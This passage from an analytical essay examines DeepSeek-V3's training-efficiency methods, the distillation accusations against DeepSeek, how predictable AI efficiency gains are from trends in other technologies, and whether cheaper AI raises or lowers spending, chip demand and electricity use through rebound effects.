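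DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an unusually large number would reduce precision only within its own group. It used a separate scale for every 128 activations (the intermediate results inside the network) and for every block of 128 by 128 weights.

The H800 chip also keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up many 8-bit products. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, this produced errors of up to nearly 2%. The engineers therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the selection of experts, at higher precision.

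To check whether 8-bit arithmetic harmed training, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes with both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The loss differed by less than 0.25%, which DeepSeek considered within normal random variation, so the method did little harm. These results don't show how much time 8-bit arithmetic saved. Interconnects estimates that the speedup was less than 2x because only part of the work used 8 bits.

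DeepSeek claimed to be the first to validate 8-bit training on an extremely large model. SemiAnalysis wrote that leading American companies had been doing it for some time. Both could be right, since those companies may not have published their results.

#### Communicating while computing

V3's experts are together too large for one chip, so DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer across 64 chips in eight servers. Every token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight chosen experts, and the results have to come back. DeepSeek calculated that moving this data would take about as long as the computation. If the chips did one and then the other, they would spend about half their time waiting.

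DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, works on two batches of text at once. While one batch is travelling between chips, the chips compute on the other, and then the two swap. DualPipe also feeds batches into the network from both ends, which reduces the time that chips spend waiting for work from earlier layers, but it requires DeepSeek to store two copies of the parameters.

The engineers also limited each token to at most four servers, because connections within a server were 3.2 times as fast as those between servers. Once a token reached a server, the faster connections delivered it to the right chips. DeepSeek reported that these measures hid almost all of the communication. It published formulas for the waiting time under different schedules, but no measurement of how long V3 would have taken without DualPipe.

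The compute and chip hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B imply about 342 trillion operations a second per chip, almost exactly V3's 343 trillion. V3's saving over Llama therefore came almost entirely from needing fewer operations. But without the 8-bit arithmetic and the overlap, V3 would probably have run much more slowly on the H800's limited connections, and communication delays could have cancelled out the saving.

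#### Predicting two tokens

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after next, which gives it more to learn from each piece of text. In DeepSeek's larger test model, this raised HumanEval from 44.5% to 53.7%, though MMLU fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. After training, DeepSeek can remove the component that makes this prediction, or use it to draft a second token that the model then checks. The draft is right 85% to 90% of the time, so drafting makes V3 produce text about 1.8 times as fast.

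### Whether DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models

All these savings estimates are based on the assumption that DeepSeek's own compute produced V3's and R1's abilities, but some of those abilities may have come from other companies' models through distillation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a Nature news article, cites media reports from January 2025 that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. SemiAnalysis also wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI, whose terms of service forbid competitors from training on its outputs.

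If the accusation is true, the published cost covers only catching up and excludes training the teacher model, just as DistilBERT's 3% excludes training BERT. If the teacher cost $100 million, a company without such a model to learn from would need to do much of that work itself.

During the review of the Nature paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add synthetic text. But they admitted that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

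The technical evidence mostly supports DeepSeek's claim that it didn't rely on OpenAI's data to train reasoning. R1-Zero needed no worked examples. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, an AI company, reviewed the paper. He told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggest it works well enough without OpenAI's data, though he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used none. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

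The dates also support DeepSeek's account. The company gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. If that is accurate, the web pages in the training data can't have included answers from OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was less for DeepSeek to copy directly.

Web text containing answers from older models such as GPT-4 could have helped V3, and DeepSeek thinks the mathematics, code and reasoning in its web data prepared the base model for reinforcement learning. But anyone who collected web pages in 2024 would have picked up similar text, so it lowered costs for many developers and does little to explain why DeepSeek's were lower than others'. Interconnects adds that the amount of ChatGPT text online makes deliberate copying harder to prove, and that a developer has little reason to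 filter out such text if it improves the model.

DeepSeek's denial covers reasoning examples and the base model's training text, but not the roughly 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks that R1 also learned from. DeepSeek had already used many of these examples for V3. According to the V3 report, the company's earlier V2.5 model wrote the answers for this kind of task and people checked them. This doesn't establish what V2.5 had learned from, and DeepSeek has not published the data.

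DeepSeek did distil from its own models, and the $10,000 for V3's post-training doesn't include the cost of training the R1-series model that served as its teacher. When DeepSeek added reasoning examples from such a teacher to the training of V2.5, its score on 500 problems from MATH rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, although its answers became about twice as long.

If this teacher cost as much to train as the released R1, counting it would add only about 5% to V3's $5.576 million. An OpenAI model could have cost far more to train, so undisclosed help from one would matter much more. Such help wouldn't change the number of chip hours DeepSeek used, but it would make it doubtful that a company with no stronger model to learn from could have built V3 for the same price.

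## How far the pace and timing of efficiency gains can be anticipated

Most of the methods in DeepSeek-V3 have publication dates, so we can check what a forecaster could have known in 2024. The forecaster would have needed different kinds of evidence to predict how fast training costs fall on average, when a large fall would come, and which company would produce it.

### Pace, judged by other technologies

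Other technologies have much longer cost records than AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the cost histories of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they made forecasts from past dates by extending the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with actual costs.

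Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Later years don't cancel the shock. After an unusually good year, cost simply keeps falling at the old average rate from its new, lower level, so forecast errors build up over time. For a forecast t years ahead, based on m past yearly changes,

error variance = s²(t + t²/m),

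where s is the typical size of a yearly shock, measured as a standard deviation in natural logarithms. The t term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The t²/m term comes from estimating the average rate on limited data, since a small mistake in the rate repeats every year.

For AI training, take an average gain of 3x a year, ten past observations and s = 0.5. The last number is an assumption, under which about two years in three bring a gain between 1.8x and 4.9x. Three years ahead:

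- The median gain is 3³, or 27x.
- The error variance is 0.25 × (3 + 9/10) = 0.975, so the standard deviation is 0.99.
- A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which means dividing and multiplying 27 by e^1.94, or about 6.9.

The range is therefore about 4x to 190x. Most of this width would remain even if the average rate were known. A forecaster who knew that it was exactly 3x would still have a range of 5x to 150x.

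Even this range is probably too narrow. In the historical tests, squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this widens the example's range to roughly 2.4x to 310x. They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. Extending their two fitted curves to an improvement rate of 3x a year gives s of about 0.54 and 0.86. With s at 0.86, the range runs from no improvement to about 740x. Both values of s are extrapolations, since the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by 2.3x a year.

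The study's results are still fairly encouraging for trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond saw clear breaks in some trends, but these were not big or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their method also gave good estimates of its own errors, which most forecasts of AI progress lack. One weakness is that they chose the 53 technologies by looking at complete histories, and excluded some, such as nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of a technology's life doesn't know whether its cost will fall, as it did for solar panels, or rise, as it did for nuclear power.

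The formula also assumes that researchers have measured past gains accurately, but in AI they have not. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites rates from 3x to 60x a year. The paper focuses on rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a model that now needs 100 times the limit will fall below it in about four years. At 60x a year, this will take under 14 months.

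The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2x to 6x a year, but this still leaves forecasts very uncertain. Over three years, those rates compound to 8x and 216x. That range is about as wide as the one from yearly shocks alone, and forecasters face both kinds of uncertainty at once. The same report estimates that progress at the upper end could reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. That is much less than the reduction of about 1,300x that 6x a year would produce in four years, and even a 100x reduction over that period requires only 3.2x a year.

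Forecasters who link progress in manufactured goods to a driver rather than to time usually choose cumulative production, on the theory that companies learn by making more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time, and that the two nearly always missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. An AI forecaster who predicted efficiency from growth in training compute instead of time might gain just as little, at least while compute keeps growing steadily.

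### Timing, and what jumps do to an average

A random walk produces many moderate shocks. Amodei's description of AI progress also includes rare gains of 10x. He didn't say how rare, so suppose one arrives every five years on average and is equally likely at any moment, while the overall average remains 3x a year.

Because gains multiply, we have to average their logarithms. A 3x annual gain is 1.10 in natural logarithms. Tenfold jumps that occur every five years on average contribute ln(10)/5, or 0.46 a year, which leaves 0.64 for ordinary progress, or about 1.9x a year. Over three years, ordinary progress amounts to about 7x, and each jump in that period multiplies the total by ten.

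| Jumps in three years | Probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 7x |
| One | 33% | 68x |
| Two | 10% | 680x |
| Three or more | 2% | 6,800x or more |

The smooth forecast for the same three years is 27x, and no row of the table is close to it. More than half the time, someone who planned for 27x would find that models cost four times as much to train as expected. In most other cases, models would cost at most 40% of the expected amount. This forecaster has the right average and knows how often jumps occur, but can't predict when one will happen beyond giving each year an 18% chance.

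Jumps also make the average hard to measure. A ten-year record contains two jumps on average, but there is a 14% chance that it contains none, which gives a measured rate of 1.9x a year, and a 9% chance that it contains four, which gives 4.8x. Two researchers studying different decades of the same process could therefore get these two rates without either making a mistake.

It is uncertain whether AI really works like this. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than their model allows. But Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as more punctuated than smooth exponential trends suggest. They attribute 72% of the gains in their reconstruction up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, from LSTMs to Transformers. Reasoning models may have brought a second very large gain since then. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*,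 a list of its research, summarises an August 2025 finding that they were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

The Transformer paper came out in June 2017 and o1-preview in September 2024. Two events seven years apart roughly fit a jump every five years, but also one every three or fifteen years.

The Transformer also shows that a sudden invention can have a gradual effect. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM grew from around 77x at 2017 compute levels to 352x at 2023 levels. Most of the benefit came over several years, as companies trained larger models, so a forecaster who missed the invention in 2017 still had plenty of time to notice its effect on costs. Jumps damage a forecast most when a method delivers its full benefit immediately, as reasoning training nearly did for R1-Zero.

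### How often other technologies have jumped

One way to estimate how often jumps occur is to count past ones. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the strength of explosives, to assess how likely sudden progress in AI was.

They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In their example, a measure rises by 2 units a year and was last at 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so the invention is a 95-year discontinuity. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the break convincing.

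| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 15 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust ones. Nuclear weapons, for instance, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%, but this is closer to an upper bound than an estimate. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started from about ninety suggestions and looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these might meet the stricter standard, which would be 8% of the 50 technologies.

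Jumps were also much more common in measures of a product's features than in measures of how well it did its job. Thirteen of the 16 feature trends, such as the size of ships, had at least one jump of ten years or more. Only two of the six performance trends did, and neither had a large one. Cost seems steadier still, though the evidence is thin. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons improved destructive power per dollar, and doubted that Eli Whitney's cotton gin brought a large jump in cost-effectiveness. The compute needed for a given capability is much more like a cost than a feature, so the lower frequencies probably apply to it.

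The investigation found no jump of ten years or more in either of the two AI trends it included. One was the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet won a contest in 2012 and convinced many researchers to use such networks. AlexNet's improvement didn't count as a jump of that size, although the comparison had only two earlier years of data.

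But none of this rules out another V3, because the study's ten-year threshold is far too high for a trend as fast as AI efficiency. At 3x a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a single gain of about 59,000x, while a 10x gain is only two years' progress. V3's 11x saving over Llama 3.1 405B put it about 21 months ahead of a 3x trend, which is too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. The historical record is a reason to doubt predictions of a sudden thousandfold saving, but the study didn't count jumps of a year or two, which are enough to ruin an investment plan.

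### Signs before V3 and R1

Forecasters could have read the technical literature to go beyond a base rate. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued and dated 36 methods used in the pre-training of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Seventeen of them were used in V3 or inspired something in it. Sixteen of the 17 were public before DeepSeek published V3's report, and the median lead was about 2.4 years.

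The oldest, a technique for dividing work within a chip, dates from February 2014. The ones most closely connected to V3's savings were much more recent:

| Method | Published | Lead before V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models with 8-bit numbers | October 2023 | 14 months |
| DeepSeek's fine-grained experts | January 2024 | 11 months |
| Predicting several tokens at once | April 2024 | 8 months |
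| Latent attention | May 2024 | 7 months |
| Balancing experts with a bias | August 2024 | 4 months |
| Reasoning training, shown by o1-preview | September 2024 | 4 months |

The strongest sign was DeepSeek-V2, in May 2024, which showed that two of V3's main ideas, latent attention and fine-grained experts, worked together in a complete model. The papers also required substantial research. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind latent attention used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5% of V3's training compute.

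These signs are more useful for predicting who will make an efficiency gain than when. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods, more than a forecaster would expect from a little-known company, and published four of them before V3. In September 2024, a forecaster listing companies likely to train a strong model cheaply would have had good reason to include DeepSeek. The list would still have been long, because developing such methods doesn't take much hardware. By Barnett's estimate, researchers limited to eight H100 chips could have developed about half of the 36. Combining them in a large model takes far more hardware, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips.

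The publication dates of the methods used in V3 did not point to a release in December 2024, because it might be four months or ten years before somebody used a method in a model like V3. Reasoning models are a bit different, because after o1-preview it was reasonable to expect a copy within a year or so, though it was harder to say how cheap the copy would be.

### Signs before V4 and V4.1-Flash

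DeepSeek's 2026 models offer a second case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the larger version, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and can handle texts of a million tokens. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, that took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3.

V4's headline savings are in inference. At one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. The savings could disappear on short texts, where attention is a small part of the work.

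#### How V4 handles long texts

V4 combines two ways to reduce the computation that attention needs as texts get longer. Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into one, then uses only the most relevant merged entries. It also keeps a small window of recent tokens uncompressed to preserve local detail. Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into each entry but uses all the entries.

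V4 also changes how layers pass information on. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running stream through a residual connection. Hyper-connections, which researchers proposed in 2024, use several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them between layers. This mixing repeats at every layer, so any amplification compounds. If each layer amplified the signal by 10%, sixty layers would amplify it about 300-fold. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers.

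In December 2025, DeepSeek published a fix in *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025). *mHC* restricts the mixing to tables of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Such mixing can only average the streams, no matter how many layers repeat it. The software produces each table by rescaling the columns and then the rows, in 20 rounds. Others picked up the idea quickly. In January, *mHC-lite* (2026) argued that the 20 rounds were unnecessary, although V4 kept them.

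The third major change was Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek credits with faster and more stable training. *DeepSeek-V4* cites papers on Muon from 2024 and 2025, and a 2025 paper for the sparse attention. V4 also kept V3's method of predicting extra tokens and, with minor adjustments, its expert design. A careful reader could therefore have guessed much of V4's design by the start of 2026. The 27% and 10% figures would have been harder to guess, because both depend on how DeepSeek combined the parts.

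#### A smaller cache again in V4.1-Flash

Later in 2026, DeepSeek released another model built to save memory, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The model is for agents, which read much more text than they write. Of the 552 billion parameters in its main network, it uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the lower 20, so most of the input can skip the upper half. DeepSeek based this on YOCO, a 2024 design.

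Several layers also share one cache, which the model stores as 4-bit numbers. The cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash uses and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model used, so a million-token text needs less than a gigabyte. Based on the dimensions in its report, V3 used about 79 times as much per token. DeepSeek cut the part of the cache kept on disk or in ordinary memory to an eighth of V4-Flash's by discarding some recent entries and approximately recalculating them when needed.

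Two other components, Engram and DSpark, also first appeared in their own papers in 2026. Engram is a memory of 196 billion extra parameters, and the model looks up only a few of them at a time. DSpark speeds up text generation by drafting tokens for the main model to check.

Training also became more efficient. In DeepSeek's tests, the base model roughly matched V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. Its training compute was about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, and V4-Pro used 2.2 times as much. A 3x-a-year trend would take almost nine months to produce that gain, and both models came out in 2026, so DeepSeek was on the trend or somewhat ahead of it. The company attributes part of the result to better data, but it published much less about the data than about the architecture.

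Smaller caches were the easiest development to foresee. DeepSeek had been shrinking them since V2, and agents gave it more and more reason to continue. A forecaster could have confidently predicted that caches would keep shrinking, and with some luck could have predicted the methods, but could hardly have predicted the size of the saving.

### Published methods that go nowhere

It is easy to trace V3's parts back to earlier papers now that V3 exists. Of 17 successful methods, 16 were public in advance, but a forecaster in 2024 needed to know what share of published methods would succeed.

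Even if every method that succeeds was visible in advance, any given method can still have a low chance of success. Suppose researchers publish 200 efficiency methods in a year and ten of them end up in leading models. A method picked at random from the 200 would have only a 5% chance of being one of the ten. We can't calculate the real percentage from Barnett's catalogue, because he started from finished models and worked backwards. He points out that the catalogue misses unsuccessful experiments, and suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much work goes into them.

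Hyper-connections were a promising published method in 2024, but they needed another idea before they worked reliably in large models. A forecast that counted on them for the next large model would have been wrong. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a method because small tests don't show how much it helps large models.

DeepSeek has also dropped methods after adopting them. V4.1-Flash dropped the heavily compressed attention that V4 had introduced earlier the same year, and it uses DSpark in place of the extra-token prediction in V3 and V4. V4 removed V3's rule that a token could visit at most four servers. DeepSeek apparently treats many of these methods as temporary, which is a reason not to add up their savings as if all of them were permanent.

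A paper alone is therefore a weak sign of a coming efficiency gain. A method's use in a full-sized model is a much stronger sign, because the company has tested it with the rest of the model. By that standard, latent attention was a good bet once DeepSeek had used it in V2, seven months before V3.

### Rates published before V3

Ho and colleagues estimated in a 2024 paper that efficiency had improved 2.8x a year, with an original 95% interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. Their estimate describes past progress, but a forecaster could have extended it before V3 came out and scored the resulting forecast afterward. Amodei's estimate of 4x a year fits V3 better, but he published it a month after the model's release.

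The interval of 1.8x to 5.3x describes uncertainty about the long-run average. A single year can differ from that average, so a one-year forecast needs a wider range. The table adds yearly shocks using Farmer and Lafond's formula, again with s = 0.5 and m = 10. The table also treats V3 as equal in quality to the models it is compared with.

| Comparison | Forecast | Range from the average only | Range with yearly shocks | Actual saving |
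|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12 months | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x | 1.0x to 7.9x | 3.6x to 9x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 12 months | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x | 1.0x to 7.9x | 11x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 5 months | 1.5x | 1.3x to 2.0x | 0.8x to 2.9x | 11x |

The central forecast of the saving was too low in every row. It was reasonably close in the comparison with Sonnet, where V3's saving falls within the narrower range if Sonnet cost less than about $30 million to train, and within the wider range if it cost up to about $44 million. The forecast failed in the comparison with Llama, even with a full year of progress and an allowance for shocks. Llama is a harsh test, though, because Meta's design was expensive, and V3's saving over Qwen2.5 72B was only 2.4x.

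How badly the forecast failed depends on the shocks that the forecaster allowed for. Three models with the same average gain of 3x a year give very different chances of a gain of 11x or more within a year. The chance is about 1 in 150 with s = 0.5, about 1 in 13 with s = 0.86, and almost 1 in 5 in the model with a 10x jump every five years.

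## Whether cheaper AI reduces spending, chip demand and electricity use

Even a forecaster who knew in 2024 how cheap V3 would be could have been wrong about Nvidia's sales, because those depend on what buyers do when AI gets cheaper. In January 2025, investors who sold chip and power stocks expected companies to get the AI they wanted with fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued the opposite, citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that people end up using more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Microsoft rents out computing power, so he had an obvious reason to prefer that view.

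### The rebound effect

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper steam power had made coal worth using for new purposes. Economists call this extra use a rebound effect, which varies in size. Suppose a driver buys a car that needs half as much fuel per mile, then drives 20% further. The driver buys 40% less fuel rather than 50% less, because the extra driving cancels part of the saving. Jevons described the extreme case, in which extra use more than cancels the saving.

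The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is 1, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 1%. Assume that e stays constant and that an efficiency gain g cuts the price of AI to 1/g of its old level. Buyers then want g^e times as much AI and pay 1/g as much for each unit, so

change in spending = g^e × 1/g = g^(e−1).

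Each unit of AI also needs only 1/g as much compute, so the same factor applies to total compute. For a 4x gain:

| Price elasticity | AI used | Spending and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | A quarter |
| 0.5 | 2x | Half |
| 1 | 4x | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 8x | 2x |

At an elasticity of 0.5, people use twice as much AI, but the industry needs half as many chips. Rising use alone therefore doesn't show that Nadella was right. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts strong rebound effects in computing, but it lists elastic demand as a necessary condition, along with the efficiency gain.

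Demand does not necessarily rise enough to offset an efficiency gain. Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but called the comparison with energy misleading. Most studies of modern energy markets find that extra use cancels only part of the saving, so total consumption falls. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more in total, while better fuel economy in cars has mainly lowered costs.

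The formula also assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving. If a company cuts the cost of running its model by three quarters but keeps the old price, customers have no reason to use the model more, and the company needs only a quarter of the chips. In that case, investors would have been right to sell, at least until a competitor forced the price down.

### Why Epoch AI expected spending to rise

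Epoch AI's argument relies on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other things, such as human labour, with AI when AI gets cheaper. As AI's price falls, its share of total spending rises if this elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. While AI is a small part of the economy, this elasticity nearly equals the price elasticity, so the test is much the same as before, though it focuses attention on what AI can replace.

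Efficiency could raise spending in two ways. The first, which Epoch AI calls the performance effect, is that a better method improves the model a developer can get from a very large training run, which makes the run more attractive. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek-V3's latent attention and handling of experts to keep helping at much larger scales. Distillation mainly helps other developers catch up and contributes much less to this effect. The second is the substitution effect, in which cheaper AI services take over work that companies used to pay people or other suppliers to do.

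The performance effect raises spending only if later gains in performance are worth more than earlier ones. On Amodei's illustrative curve, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. Doubling efficiency adds about 6 points at any budget, but the next tenfold increase in spending still adds 20. A developer who valued every point equally would therefore have no more reason than before to raise its budget, and would get a better model for the same money. Later points could be worth more if, for example, a model that completes 80% of a job still needs a human supervisor and one that completes 99% doesn't.

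As evidence, Epoch AI cites the past decade, when spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending. It is weaker evidence that efficiency gains caused the increase, since spending might have grown just as fast for other reasons.

Epoch AI also presents the best counterexample to its own view. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the cost of computation, adjusted for inflation, fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. After the dot-com boom collapsed, the share fell to about 0.6% by early 2025, even though computers kept getting cheaper.

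Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated. Someone who already owns a smartphone gets little from a second one, however cheap it is. In the formula, e had been above 1 for decades and then fell below 1. A forecaster who predicted continued growth in 1999 would have had 40 years of supporting data and been wrong almost immediately.

Epoch AI thinks AI could be an exception to this pattern because it might eventually replace human workers across the economy. Companies would then have reason to spend about as much on compute as they now spend on wages, which make up about 60% of American GDP, or 100 times computing's share. Epoch AI accepts that further efficiency would cut spending if AI stalls at the level of chatbots.

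So a forecast of chip demand depends on a forecast of AI capability, which was still uncertain in October 2026. That month, Epoch AI published an article on whether there would be enough work for hundreds of millions of AI agents. Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper to use

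To apply the formula to inference, a forecaster needs to know how fast prices are falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. This accounts for the long answers that reasoning models write, which a price per token does not.

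They then estimated how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 11.5x. On problems in the style of the AIME, it fell 11.7x a year, with an interval of 5.3x to 25.9x. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, was 4.7x a year, but it came from only 13 data points, and the interval includes the possibility that the price didn't fall.

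Averages like these combine very different rates for strong and weak models. The price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of 31 a year among the highest-scoring models, but by a factor of only 1.7 among the weakest.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3x to 18x a year. Each benchmark had only five to seven record holders, so that range is rough. This rise is consistent with falling inference prices. If the price of inference falls 10x but a slightly better score takes 100x as much inference, the record holder costs 10x more to run. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant.

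The philosopher Toby Ord has worried about this burden because it recurs with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. If the cost falls 5x a year, a task that costs $100 with today's best model would cost $20 next year and $4 the year after. Customers satisfied with an existing capability pay less each year, but those who always want the best model may pay more.

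#### The price of a typical model

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates how the price of a typical model changes over time when quality is held constant, much as a statistical agency would for computers or cars. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores, then used a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from the effect of the date.

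From January 2025 to July 2026, this quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index that followed the same models from month to month fell only 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. The average list price in Zhu's data rose slightly.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 accounted for about a third of the February drop. Zhu found no clear fall between January and July 2026, so extending the 2025 trend would have given a poor forecast for those months.

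Even the 40% estimate depends heavily on the capability scale. Zhu suspected that six of the ten benchmarks used to keep the scale comparable over time had leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall to about 29% a year, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. With all ten benchmarks included, other reasonable statistical choices gave falls of up to 59% a year.

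The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a result for the price per completed task, but the revised version withdraws it. Of the three variants of this index, one fell and two rose, and all the intervals included zero. Zhu also had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to earlier months. The index therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary completed task has become cheaper.

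| What the estimate follows | Source | Yearly change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given performance on tasks, since 2023 | Epoch AI | Falls 13x |
| Running a benchmark at a given score | Gundlach and colleagues | Falls 5x to 10x |
| A typical token at constant capability | Zhu | Falls 1.7x |
| The same model's tokens | Zhu | Falls 1.07x |
| Running the record-holding model | Gundlach and colleagues | Rises 3x to 18x |

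Only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest options appear in Zhu's task data, so Epoch AI's 13x and Zhu's index can't confirm or refute each other. The faster rates of price decline apply to buyers who are always ready to switch to the cheapest adequate model. Many customers aren't, so the price they respond to falls more slowly.

The price of AI can also fall by more than the computation it requires. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the price drop to competition and cheaper hardware, and estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about 3x a year. If the price falls 6x while the computation per task falls only 3x, and e is 0.8, customers use 6^0.8, or 4.2 times, as much AI. Spending then falls by 30%, but total computation rises by 40% (4.2/3). Investors in chipmakers and investors in power companies could therefore need different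 forecasts.

### How customers respond to lower prices

The best direct estimate of e comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, and checks many of its other findings against usage at Microsoft Azure.

Elasticity is hard to measure because prices and demand affect each other. A provider might cut its price because few people are buying, which would make low prices look ineffective. Several companies often host the same open model, so the researchers compared how usage shifted when those companies' prices changed from day to day. They admit that this doesn't fully remove the problem.

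They found elasticities just above 1 for a single provider's version of a model. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 4x efficiency gain would raise spending by only about 15%. Even that estimate is too high for the market as a whole, because when one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from another host running the same model and add nothing to total demand. The researchers therefore consider a Jevons effect unlikely in the short run. If the market's elasticity is 0.8, a 4x gain would cut spending by about a quarter.

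Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and one works partly at Amazon. Both companies sell computing power, so they would have preferred a different finding.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise describes overall demand as inelastic. It also reports some evidence of a Jevons paradox, in which people used very cheap models for so many more tasks that total token use rose. But more tokens don't necessarily mean more compute, because the compute needed per token can fall faster than use grows, as in the table above, where use doubles while chip demand halves.

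These estimates are much more reliable for next week than for the next five years. A developer can switch hosts in an afternoon, but it takes far longer to build a product that makes sense only when AI costs a tenth as much, or to reorganise a company around AI. Long-run elasticity could easily be above 1 without showing up in day-to-day data.

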